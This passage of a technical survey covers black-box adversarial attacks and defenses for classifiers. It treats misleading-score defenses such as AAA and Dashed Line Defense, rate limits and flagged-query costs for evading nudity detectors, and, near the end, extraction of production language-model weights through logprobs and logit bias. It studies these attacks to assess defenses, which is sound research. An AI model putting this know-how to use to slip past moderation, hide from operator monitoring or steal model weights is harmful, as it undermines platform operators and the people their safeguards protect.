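An operator can make such errors rarer by classifying many noisy copies of each query and returning the majority label. Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and found that, even with 100 copies per query, repeated attempts pushed accuracy below that of a version that used the same noise every time. The method also multiplies the computation needed for each query, and Qin and colleagues note that it helps the attacker estimate the gradient, because the operator now does the averaging that the attacker would otherwise have to do.

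These errors make attack success rates harder to compare. Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the final image fools the classifier in most of its runs. This rule doesn't cover attackers who need only one error. Under other counting rules, more noise can seem to help the attacker. When Byun and colleagues doubled ν from 0.01 to 0.02 on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's success rate after 10,000 queries rose from 22.7% to 30.1%, probably because the noise caused more of the errors.

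## Returning misleading scores: from AAA to Dashed Line Defense

An attacker can average out random noise by repeating a query, because the errors differ each time. Averaging doesn't help if the operator distorts scores by a fixed rule, because the same image then always gets the same false score. Several defenses use such a rule to make an attacker's progress look like failure without changing the top label.

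### Adversarial Attack on Attackers

The best known defense that returns misleading scores is Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which Chen, Huang and colleagues published in 2022. It changes the classifier's raw scores before the classifier converts them into probabilities. Margins between raw scores can be well above 1, unlike the margins in the earlier examples.

AAA divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ = 6 and reverses the trend inside each one. If L is the true margin and c is the midpoint of its interval, the operator returns one of these:

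linear form: c − (L − c)

sine form: L − 0.7τ · sin(2π(L − c)/τ)

In the interval from 0 to 6, the midpoint is 3:

| True margin | Linear form returns | Sine form returns |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.6 |

Suppose Square Attack has reached a true margin of 4.5 and tries a change that would lower it to 3. Under the linear form, the returned margin rises from 1.5 to 3, so the attack discards the change. It keeps a change that raises the true margin to 5.5, because the returned margin falls to 0.5. The attack gets stuck at a true margin just below 6. Under the sine form, it lowers the true margin from 5.5 to about 4.3 and then gets stuck, because lowering it further raises the returned margin until the true margin reaches about 1.7.

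When the true margin is between 6 and 12, AAA always returns a margin in that range, so customers still get a rough idea of the model's confidence. AAA also tries to correct that confidence. It computes a calibrated value by dividing the raw scores by a constant chosen on test images, then adjusts the scores to match both the false margin and the calibrated confidence as closely as possible. This takes 100 small optimization steps, but they involve only the scores, so the time per CIFAR-10 image rose just from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds.

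The average calibration error fell from 3.52% to 2.46% on CIFAR-10. *Random Logit Scaling* confirms that the sine form also reduces the error on another network, from 2.68% to 2.20%. But individual scores can be far off. In a two-class model, a margin of 5.5 means 99.6% confidence, while the linear form's false margin of 0.5 means 62%. By a rough calculation, the optimization settles at about 72%. A customer who sends uncertain pictures to a human reviewer would send this one needlessly.

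### Results before the break

Chen, Huang and colleagues ran Square Attack with 2,500 queries per image, at ε = 8/255 (about 0.03) on CIFAR-10 and half that on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy for the linear form:

| Defense | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 0.09% | 77.11% | 9.25% |
| Random noise | 91.05% | 49.15% | 75.32% | 50.54% |
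| Adversarial training | 87.02% | 67.44% | 66.30% | 51.11% |
| AAA | 94.84% | 80.59% | 77.17% | 62.51% |

On CIFAR-10, AAA's accuracy fell to 81.36% after 100 queries and barely fell further over the next 2,400. QueryNet, an attack that trains substitute models on the query results, reduced accuracy to 49.63%.

An obvious way for an attacker to respond is to reverse the search direction. When Chen, Huang and colleagues made Square Attack raise the returned margin instead of lowering it, the linear form's accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.4% to 57.3%. They designed the sine form to prevent this, and its accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.4%. However, they tested these adaptive attacks with only 100 queries. They also argued that real attackers would struggle to discover which defense they faced, which conflicts with the usual assumption that the attacker knows the defense.

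### Reversing direction

Fu and colleagues broke both forms in 2026 with an attack that alternates between lowering and raising the returned margin. It starts by lowering the margin and switches direction whenever 23 attempts in a row bring no improvement.

Against the linear form, an attacker stuck at a true margin just below 6 switches to raising the returned margin, which lowers the true margin to 0. Against the sine form, the attacker gets stuck at a true margin of 4.3, raises the returned margin until the true margin is 1.7, then lowers the returned margin until the label changes. The attacker can also retrace its path each time it switches direction, which is probably why the sine form held up better. On the ImageNet network RegNet-Y, accuracy with the linear form fell from 79.9% under the ordinary attack to 17.5% under the attack that switches direction. With the sine form, it fell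 from 61.7% to 41.5%.

*Random Logit Scaling* introduces nearly the same attack under the name Pendulum. It raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4% against the sine form of AAA on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 10,000 queries. Successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average, compared with 115 on the undefended network. AAA therefore still slows an attacker who knows about it, but at $1.50 per thousand queries, a successful attack would cost only about $4.40 on average.

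### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues concluded that any smooth stretch of the returned margin gives the attacker a direction to follow. Their own method, Dashed Line Defense, breaks the curve into short pieces that alternate between two branches. Let b be the start of the interval that contains the true margin, and r the distance of the true margin above b. The operator returns one of these:

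upper branch: b + hτ + (1 − h)r

lower branch: b + hτ − hr

On the upper branch, the returned margin falls when the true one does. On the lower branch, it rises. With the recommended τ = 6 and h = 0.3, the branches are b + 1.8 + 0.7r and b + 1.8 − 0.3r. The operator cuts each interval into 50 slices, each 0.12 wide, and uses the two branches in alternate slices. Around a true margin of 3, this gives:

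| True margin | Branch | Returned margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | lower | 0.87 |
| 2.9 | upper | 3.83 |
| 2.8 | lower | 0.96 |
| 2.7 | upper | 3.69 |
| 2.6 | lower | 1.02 |

An attacker at 2.9 accepts the step to 2.8. From there, 2.7 and 2.6 both look worse, and only a step backwards, such as to 3.1, looks better. Reversing the search direction gets the attacker from 2.8 to 2.7, but on the upper branch it leads back up to 2.9.

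The scores become erratic for customers too. In a two-class model, the defense would report a true margin of 2.9 as 98% confidence and a margin of 2.8 as 72%.

### The theorems and their assumptions

Fu and colleagues prove two theorems about a variant that picks the branch at random for each query, using the upper one with probability p. They make three assumptions. The original picture has a margin of at least τ, the attack never moves further than some fixed distance in one step, and a step of that length changes the margin by less than some amount Δ. An ordinary attack, even with unlimited queries, then succeeds with probability at most

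p^⌊(τ − Δ)/Δ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The attack has to cross the last interval in steps smaller than Δ, and it gets trapped the first time it lands on the lower branch. With τ = 6, p = 0.5 and Δ = 0.5, it has to land on the upper branch 11 times in a row, which has a chance of about 0.05%.

The result depends heavily on Δ, with a limit of 50% at Δ = 3 and 100% above that. A small Δ is unrealistic for Square Attack, the only attack tested, because its opening stripes change every pixel by the full perturbation budget. In the experiments, Square Attack succeeded on about 30% of images against the random variant on one network.

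By the second theorem, the direction-reversing attack has to reverse at least 2⌊(τ − 2Δ)/Δ⌋p(1 − p) times on average. With the same numbers, that is five reversals. If the attacker waits for 23 failures before each, they take 115 queries, which an attacker can easily make.

Fu and colleagues don't recommend the random variant, because an attacker can repeat a query until both branches have appeared and then follow the upper one. They say this takes five queries on average when p = 0.5, but the correct figure is three. The version with fixed slices always gives the same answer to the same query, so repeating it reveals nothing new. The theorems don't strictly apply to this version, but the two performed almost identically.

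### Testing the worst-case claim

The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that each network classified correctly, with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries per picture. Fu and colleagues ran four versions of Square Attack: the standard one, one that reversed direction, one that accepted half the changes that looked worse ("exploring"), and one that used simulated annealing, which accepts many such changes at first and fewer later. The table gives the remaining accuracy in percent. "DLD" stands for Dashed Line Defense, and the noise columns show results for the Random Noise Defense of Qin and colleagues.

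| Network and attack | No defense | DLD, fixed | DLD, random | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Noise, ν = 0.01 | Noise, ν = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WideResNet-50**, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.4 | 95.8 |
| Standard | 1.6 | 72.3 | 70.2 | 73.4 | 52.4 | 46.4 | 53.3 |
| Exploring | 36.4 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 70.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 | 53.1 |
| Annealing | 58.1 | 60.9 | 61.3 | 61.9 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 56.2 |
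| Reversing | 5.9 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 22.2 | 36.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |
| **RegNet-Y**, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.7 | 95.7 |
| Standard | 3.1 | 76.4 | 76.9 | 79.9 | 61.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Exploring | 32.4 | 69.4 | 69.2 | 76.7 | 62.1 | 56.7 | 56.3 |
| Annealing | 61.5 | 66.3 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 62.6 | 62.5 | 58.4 |
| Reversing | 6.9 | 77.7 | 78.6 | 17.5 | 41.5 | 57.6 | 58.2 |
| **MaxViT-T**, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.5 |
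| Standard | 15.1 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 91.9 | 70.5 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| Exploring | 56.7 | 84.2 | 84.6 | 89.6 | 78.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| Annealing | 78.0 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 77.3 | 78.4 | 76.1 |
| Reversing | 39.1 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 40.6 | 56.3 | 77.0 | 76.3 |

Dashed Line Defense clearly beats AAA against the direction-reversing attack. Fu and colleagues also claim that it outperforms earlier defenses "even under worst-case adaptive attacks". They use "worst-case" to mean the lowest accuracy in each column. For Dashed Line Defense, the lowest accuracy always comes from annealing.

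But annealing is a weak attack, leaving an undefended WideResNet-50 at 58.1% accuracy, whereas the standard attack leaves it at 1.6%. With the defense, accuracy under annealing is 60.9%. In a second test with an ℓ2 budget, annealing leaves MaxViT-T at 81.5% accuracy with the defense and 81.6% without it.

The settings help explain this. At the starting temperature of 25, annealing has a 96% chance of accepting a change that raises the returned margin by 1. The temperature takes about 1,070 steps to fall to 1, where the chance is still 37%. The attack therefore spends a large part of its 2,500 queries moving almost at random. Fu and colleagues chose the settings that worked best for the attacker, but only among settings for this method.

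They also describe the annealing result as a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. But on WideResNet-50, a defender facing annealing would do better by switching to AAA's linear form, which leaves 61.9%.

All four attacks are versions of Square Attack. Fu and colleagues left out Bandit and SignHunter because both attacks were too weak in initial tests. None of the four averages repeated answers, so the noise columns are probably too favourable to the noise defenses as well. Label-only attacks were out of scope because the defense never changes a label.

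### Recovering the true margin

A much stronger attack seems possible, though Fu and colleagues didn't test it. They assume that an attacker can't tell which branch an answer came from, but within each interval the lower branch returns only values up to b + 1.8 and the upper branch only values above that. An attacker who knows τ and h can therefore identify the branch and solve for r. For example, a returned margin of 0.96 must come from the lower branch, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.96)/0.3 = 2.8. A returned margin of 3.69 must come from the upper branch, so the true margin is (3.69 − 1.8)/0.7 = 2.7.

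This takes no extra queries, and it works if the service returns probabilities, because the difference between their logarithms equals the difference between the raw scores. The attacker could then run the standard attack on the recovered margins. If the service returns unrounded scores, accuracy on WideResNet-50 should fall to about 1.6%, as if there were no defense.

Keeping τ and h secret wouldn't help much, because subtracting the lower branch from the upper one leaves exactly r, whatever τ and h are. An attacker can therefore use two nearly identical pictures that fall on different branches to estimate how far the true margin is above the start of its interval. In the example, the difference is 3.69 − 0.96 = 2.73.

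### Random Logit Scaling

*Random Logit Scaling* multiplied the raw scores by a random factor between 0.5 and 1,000. This reduced Square Attack's success rate on ImageNet from 100% to 48.5%, compared with 57.2% for AAA's sine form. The paper also tested the defense on CIFAR-10 against averaging scores over repeated queries. The attack's success rate was 36% with one query per image and about 73% with 100.

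An attacker who sees at least three raw scores could cancel the random factor without averaging, by dividing the margin by the gap between the first and third scores. If the true scores are 8, 5 and 2, a factor of 3 turns them into 24, 15 and 6, and a factor of 0.5 turns them into 4, 2.5 and 1. The margin is 9 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, but the ratio is 0.5 in both. The ratio still reaches zero when the label is about to change. If the service returns probabilities instead, large factors push most of them so close to 0 or 1 that rounding may make the ratio impossible to recover.

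### Counter-Samples

Bokobza and Mirsky (2024), in *Counter-Samples*, mislead the attacker by changing the picture instead of the scores. The defense stores no queries. For each one, the operator adds a little random noise, notes the predicted label ŷ and moves the picture a few steps toward that label:

new x = x − α · (gradient of the loss for ŷ at x)

The operator then returns the scores of the altered picture. An attacker who has brought a cat picture close to the decision boundary gets the scores of a much more typical cat, and so learns little about the original picture from small differences between probes. The operator can compute this gradient exactly, while the attacker has to estimate one from many queries.

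*Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez et al., 2021) had proposed the same idea without the noise. It proves that a simple random-search attack cannot succeed if the defender moves the picture back along the attacker's direction at least as far as the attacker moved it. This suggests that an attacker could counter the defense by taking longer steps than the defender.

Bokobza and Mirsky tested ten untargeted attacks with 10,000 queries each at ε = 0.05. According to the journal version, *Counter-Samples* (2025), an average of 74.7% of attacks failed on ImageNet and 67.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 13% and 3.5% without a defense. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one percentage point.

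The method adds almost nothing against label-only attacks, because moving a picture toward its predicted label doesn't change the label. HopSkipJump failed on 48.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures against Counter-Samples and 48.4% against noise alone, while adversarial training raised this to 92.2%. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) had found the same weakness in the earlier method. That method's designers reported 79.2% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but the label-only attack RayS reduced this to 66.6%, the same as for the classifier without the defense. The earlier method also made classification eight times slower.

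Bokobza and Mirsky tried two adaptive attacks of their own. In the first, the attacker averaged up to ten answers per query, with ten times the total budget. This defeated NES's noise-only opponents completely on CIFAR-10, but against Counter-Samples the failure rate of NES only fell from 76.4% to 71.5%. In the second, the attacker took longer steps. The table gives the share of NES attacks that failed:

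| Step size | CIFAR-10, noise only | CIFAR-10, Counter-Samples | ImageNet, noise only | ImageNet, Counter-Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 76.4% | 7.5% | 65.8% |
| Twice as long | 2.0% | 46.5% | 11.3% | 38.3% |
| Ten times as long | 21.5% | 20.4% | 53.1% | 75.9% |

Counter-Samples did no better than noise alone against the longest steps on CIFAR-10. Bokobza and Mirsky call the defense robust on ImageNet because the attack failed more often at ten times the normal step, but an attacker would choose the doubled step, with which the attack succeeded on more than 60% of pictures. They didn't try combining longer steps with averaging, or making larger changes in Square Attack, which already succeeded on about half of the pictures with its ordinary settings.

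## Rate limits, prices and the cost of flagged queries

An operator can also make answers slower or more expensive to get without changing the model or the answers themselves. A rate limit caps the number of queries a customer can send in a given time, and per-query pricing adds a charge for each one. A proof-of-work requirement makes the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it gets an answer. These measures help only if the attack takes more time or money than the attacker will spend.

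### From queries to days and dollars

By default, Google Cloud lets each customer project send up to 1,800 images a minute for labelling. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing*, the first 1,000 images a month are free and further ones cost $1.50 per thousand, up to five million. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition* costs $1 per thousand images for the first million. The table applies Google's rate limit and prices to attacks from earlier sections, run from one account. The last column uses a much stricter limit of 2,400 queries a day, which *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) reports as X's limit on posts.

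| Attack | Queries | Time at Google's limit | Price | Time at 2,400 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, labels, untargeted | 39 | about a second | free | same day |
| NES, scores, targeted | 11,550 | 6 minutes | $16 | 5 days |
| Boundary Attack, labels | 1.2 million | 11 hours | $1,800 | 500 days |
| NES, labels, targeted | 2.7 million | 25 hours | $4,050 | 1,125 days |

Google's limit delays the longest of these attacks by only about a day. The stricter limit would make the two slowest attacks impractical from one account, but would do nothing against an attack that needs 39 queries.

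Ten accounts could send the 2.7 million queries in two and a half hours, but this would only reduce the cost from $4,049 to $4,035, even if each account had its own free allowance. With 2,700 accounts, the attack would cost nothing, but it still couldn't finish instantly because it makes about 1,080 gradient estimates one after another. An attacker who only wants more speed may not need a second account, since Google counts the quota per project and customers can ask for a higher one. Google says the quotas are meant to ensure fairness and reduce spikes in use.

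*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), which studies the rigging of language-model rankings, adds up an attacker's costs as

⌈N/m⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + a fixed cost

where N is the number of actions and m is how many one account can perform. A price raises the second term. A rate limit lowers m when the attacker has a deadline, so 11,550 queries in one day would take five accounts at 2,400 each.

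### Why total queries can be the wrong measure

The formula treats all queries alike. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr argue that this is wrong for classifiers that look for bad content, such as nudity or malware. Someone can upload a thousand holiday photographs without trouble, but a few uploads that the classifier labels as nudity may get the account suspended. They call an upload of this kind a flagged query. (The flag here is the classifier's own label, not a stateful detector's finding that two queries are similar.) The attacker should therefore try to minimise

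(all queries × c₀) + (flagged queries × c_flagged)

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

Debenedetti and colleagues counted flagged queries in existing label-only attacks by running untargeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier and treating each picture's original label as the forbidden one. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a median distance of 10 in ℓ2 or 8/255 in ℓ∞. The OPT and Sign-OPT attacks search for the direction in which the boundary is closest.

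| Attack | Norm | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

About half of HopSkipJump's queries are flagged because the attack works at the decision boundary. Its binary search queries and its probes for estimating a direction are as likely to land on the forbidden side as on the allowed side. Nearly all of a score-based attack's queries are flagged until it succeeds, because it starts from the forbidden picture.

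### Approaching the boundary from the unflagged side

An attacker can find the boundary with a single flagged query by starting at the unflagged image and moving toward the original in small steps until the classifier flags an image. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to try every floor from the bottom up, but with two, you can go up several floors at a time until the first egg breaks, then use the second to check the floors you just skipped.

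If the attacker divides the line between the two images into 10,000 steps, the options are:

| Search | Queries, at most | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 14 | about 7 |
| Large steps, then small ones | about 200 | at most 2 |
| Small steps only | 10,000 | at most 1 |

RayS can sometimes avoid flagged queries altogether. It only has to check whether a new direction is better than the old one, so the stealthy version stops as soon as it finds an unflagged image at 90% of the old distance.

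The probes that estimate a direction are harder to improve. Each one gives only a yes-or-no answer, and half of the probes are flagged. The stealthy HopSkipJump therefore uses OPT's method, which can measure the distance to the boundary along each direction in small steps.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested the attacks on ordinary ImageNet labels, a classifier that separates dogs from everything else, and a nudity classifier. Across the three, stealthy RayS needed 103 to 181 flagged queries to reach a perturbation of 8/255, less than half as many as RayS. On ordinary ImageNet, it sent 103 flagged queries and roughly 290 unflagged ones, compared with 244 and 84 for RayS. A version that takes large steps and then small ones needed fewer of both than RayS, about 138 flagged and 77 unflagged.

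Stealth was far more expensive for ℓ2 attacks. On ordinary ImageNet, stealthy HopSkipJump cut the flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but raised the unflagged ones from 799 to about 1.1 million. At Google's price, the unflagged queries would cost $1,700. By these figures, stealth is worthwhile only if the extra cost of a flagged query is at least 3,300 times the cost of an ordinary one.

### A commercial nudity detector

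Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial detector that rates pictures for explicit content from 1 to 5, and they counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a flag. They used 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had rated as explicit. To reach a median distance of 32/255, RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, while Stealthy RayS needed 311, with 79 flagged. The changes were noticeable, but the pictures were still explicit. This detector was harder to fool than the other models, probably because it accepts only whole brightness levels, so the attack can't measure very small improvements.

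The detector charged the same for every query and was meant to receive explicit pictures. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated the cost of a flagged query on a real platform using Meta's policy at the time, which stopped an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. At seven flagged queries per account, RayS would need 25 accounts and stealthy RayS would need 12. The researchers also guessed that X suspends accounts after five to ten violations, and concluded that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one.

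That makes stealthy RayS clearly worthwhile, but stealthy HopSkipJump only marginally so. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that the stealthy attacks treat unflagged queries as free. At 2,400 posts a day per account, sending 1.1 million queries in one day would take about 470 accounts. At ten violations per account, the 953 flagged queries of ordinary HopSkipJump would use up only 96.

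### The best place to split the search

Salmani and colleagues adapt the search to any cost ratio. If a flagged query costs c times as much as an unflagged one, their asymmetric search places each query 1/(c + 1) of the way from the unflagged end of the interval to the flagged end. For c = 9, that is a tenth of the way. In the earlier example, with the boundary at 0.30 and the unflagged image at 1, the search would query 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on. The first flagged query would be the twelfth, at 0.28.

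The best split point can be derived directly. Suppose the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, and the attacker queries the point a fraction p of the way from the unflagged end. With probability p, the classifier flags the query and a fraction p of the interval remains. Otherwise, 1 − p remains. The expected cost of the query is

pc + (1 − p)

and the logarithm of the interval's length shrinks on average by

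H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The attacker wants the lowest cost per unit of H. Setting the derivative of the ratio to zero gives

(c − 1)H = (pc + 1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/p]

Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

p = (1 − p)ᶜ

A flagged answer costs as much as c unflagged answers, so it should shrink the interval as much as they do combined. The next table compares this rule with that of Salmani and colleagues. Its last three columns give the average cost of halving the interval in a very fine search.

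| c | Best p | 1/(c + 1) | Cost, midpoint | Cost, 1/(c + 1) | Cost, best p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 38% | 33% | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 16% | 9% | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 50.5 | 24.7 | 20.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.52% | 0.10% | 500 | 175 | 132 |

Salmani and colleagues say that their rule minimises the expected cost. It comes close for small c, but at c = 1,000 it costs a third more than the best split. In their measurements at c = 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as their rule, close to the 2.9 in the table.

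### Moving the probes away from the boundary

HopSkipJump uses over 90% of its queries to estimate directions, so a better search alone saves little. Salmani and colleagues also move the centre of the probes from the boundary into the unflagged region, so that fewer probes are flagged. They then weight the answers so that the flagged and unflagged groups count equally. If 90% of the answers are unflagged, each unflagged answer gets a weight of 0.1 and each flagged answer a weight of 0.9. HopSkipJump does much the same by subtracting the average answer.

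Each shifted probe gives less information about the direction, so the attacker needs more of them. If the boundary is nearly flat, 100 ordinary probes (50 flagged) are about as accurate as 186 shifted probes (19 flagged) or 887 probes shifted further (9 flagged). At c = 1,000, the last option costs about a fifth as much as the first. In practice, the attacker has to guess how far to shift the probes, because the right distance depends on the unknown angle of the boundary.

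The next table shows the median ℓ2 distance each attack reached for a fixed total cost, before and after the changes, on an ImageNet network, ViT-B/32. GeoDA and CGBA are related to HopSkipJump. SurFree doesn't estimate directions, so its modified version uses only the new search.

| Attack | c = 100, total cost 150,000 | c = 1,000, total cost 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 5.13 → 3.68 | 16.12 → 6.35 |
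| HopSkipJump | 4.21 → 2.06 | 22.46 → 10.74 |
| GeoDA | 3.97 → 2.03 | 9.83 → 4.35 |
| CGBA | 2.13 → 1.42 | 9.67 → 5.61 |

Salmani and colleagues report improvements of up to 40% in some settings, and several results in the table are better than that. These percentages are reductions in the size of the change at a given cost, not reductions in the cost itself. The gains were small when flagged queries cost only twice as much as others. On another network, HopSkipJump's distance fell from 2.24 to 2.13 and GeoDA's rose slightly. When only flagged queries counted toward the cost, all four adapted attacks beat stealthy HopSkipJump on ResNet-50.

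### Whether the operator would notice

Even 79 flagged queries could reveal an attacker. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) criticize researchers for usually assuming that the operator never reacts. They argue that a classifier's operator could block accounts or tighten rate limits while the attack is still running, much as a login page locks an account after a few wrong passwords.

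An attacker can try to hide by sending ordinary queries between attack queries. Eykholt and colleagues tested this against a version of Blacklight that remembered only the last 50 queries, and they report that attackers who inserted more than 35 rounds of ordinary pictures between attack rounds succeeded almost every time. But each ordinary picture adds time and expense, and an attacker who inserts too few is detected.

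How much 79 flags stand out depends on how many the operator normally sees. If a platform receives 300 million images a day and flags 0.1% of them, the attack adds 79 flags to the usual 300,000. Spread over 12 accounts, those 79 would look like they came from a dozen ordinary offenders. The operator of a small forum that normally flags two pictures a day would notice them immediately.

A large platform could still find the attack by running a stateful detector on only the flagged pictures. If one upload in a thousand is flagged, this would take much less computation than comparing every upload, and it would rarely affect customers who send harmless pictures. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't design their attacks to evade such comparisons.

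### Proof of work and who else pays

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) make customers solve a puzzle before they get an answer. The customer's computer has to find a string that, when added to text from the operator, produces a hash whose first k bits are zero. This takes 2ᵏ tries on average, but the operator can check the result with a single hash.

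To stop people from copying a model, the defense gives harder puzzles to customers who seem to be learning too much about it. The operator trains a group of models on its own data and scores a query as more revealing when those models disagree about it. It adds up each customer's scores and compares the total with that expected from a legitimate customer after the same number of queries. The puzzle time grows as 1.0075ˣ, where x is the difference between the two totals, so it doubles every 93 units.

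The table gives some of the results on CIFAR-10:

| Customer | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
| Copier with photographs of other things | 30,000 | 494 s | 86,185 s | 87.8% |
| Copier with the right kind of pictures | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |

The most successful copier lost only 31 seconds. Dziedzic and colleagues didn't test attacks that search for adversarial examples, but many of those would probably finish before the puzzles became hard. At the rate of the copier in the second row, 100 queries would make the puzzle only about 45% longer. Queries near the decision boundary might count as more revealing, because the operator's models are likely to disagree there. But the attacker could switch accounts to start again from zero. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest preventing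 account switching from helping by setting the difficulty for each query separately, but leave this to future work.

The defense also slows down honest customers. Dziedzic and colleagues accept up to a doubling of their time, and people with slower computers wait longer. Customers with unusual pictures could wait much longer still. The copier in the second row sent ordinary photographs of things the model wasn't trained on and needed 174 times as long. An honest customer with similar photographs would get the same puzzles.

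Giving everyone the same puzzle avoids that problem but does little to slow short attacks. *NGCaptcha* (2025) proposes a puzzle for website visitors that takes a browser one or two seconds to solve, so 100,000 visits would take days of computing. If an image classifier required it for every query, an attack with 39 queries would take about a minute longer, while an honest customer with a million photographs would need about 17 days of computing on one machine. The operator could require a puzzle only once per session, but *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), which proposes access tests for AI agents, notes that a client can pass one test and then use that pass for many scripted operations.

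## Restricting and monitoring language-model APIs

An attacker may query a language model to copy it rather than fool it. In this attack, called model extraction, the attacker tries to recover some of the model's weights or train another model to behave like it. The operator can again respond by returning less information or monitoring who sends queries. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all changed their services to make copying harder, so some of the evidence comes from deployed systems.

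### Token probabilities and logit bias

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 of them. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Customers' programs access the model through an application programming interface (API). Some APIs return logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Some also accept a logit bias, a number chosen by the customer that the operator adds to a token's logit. Customers can use it to keep the model to a fixed set of answers. In 2023, OpenAI allowed biases from −100 to 100 on up to 300 tokens.

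An attacker can use a logit bias to see the scores of tokens that the API would otherwise leave out of its list of top logprobs. Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 10 and another token has −3. The attacker adds 20 to the second, raising it to 17. If no other token comes close, the API now returns logprobs of about −7.001 and −0.001. These differ by 7, just like the logits 10 and 17, because converting logits to logprobs subtracts the same amount from each. Subtracting the bias shows that the second token's true logit is 13 below the first. When an API returns five logprobs, each query can measure four tokens against the most likely one, so measuring a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries.

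### What the scores reveal about the last layer

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used such scores to recover weights. The last layer of a typical language model multiplies the hidden state, a list of h numbers, by a matrix W with one row per token. The hidden width h is usually a few thousand, far less than the vocabulary size, so a few thousand numbers determine the logits for all 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary of that size.

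A model with four tokens and a hidden width of 2 works the same way. If the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), a hidden state (a, b) gives the logits a, b, a + b and 2a − b:

| Prompt | Hidden state, which the attacker can't see | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| 3 | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |

The third set of logits is the second minus the first. Any further prompt will also produce a linear combination of the first two, however many tokens the vocabulary has. An attacker who counts the sets of logits that aren't linear combinations of earlier ones will therefore stop at 2, the hidden width.

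In a real model, rounding errors keep the combinations from being exact. The attacker instead computes the singular values of the table of answers, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for a sharp drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, slightly more than 2,048 prompts were enough to produce an estimate of 2,047. The estimates were about as close for five of six open models. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, the attack found 757, and Carlini and colleagues showed that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

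The attacker can also recover most of W from the answers. In the example, the first two sets of logits, written as columns, equal W multiplied by a matrix with columns (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker doesn't know this second matrix, so they recover W with its columns mixed together in an unknown way. More queries can't undo the mixing, because a model with a mixed W and correspondingly altered hidden states would give exactly the same answers.

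With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
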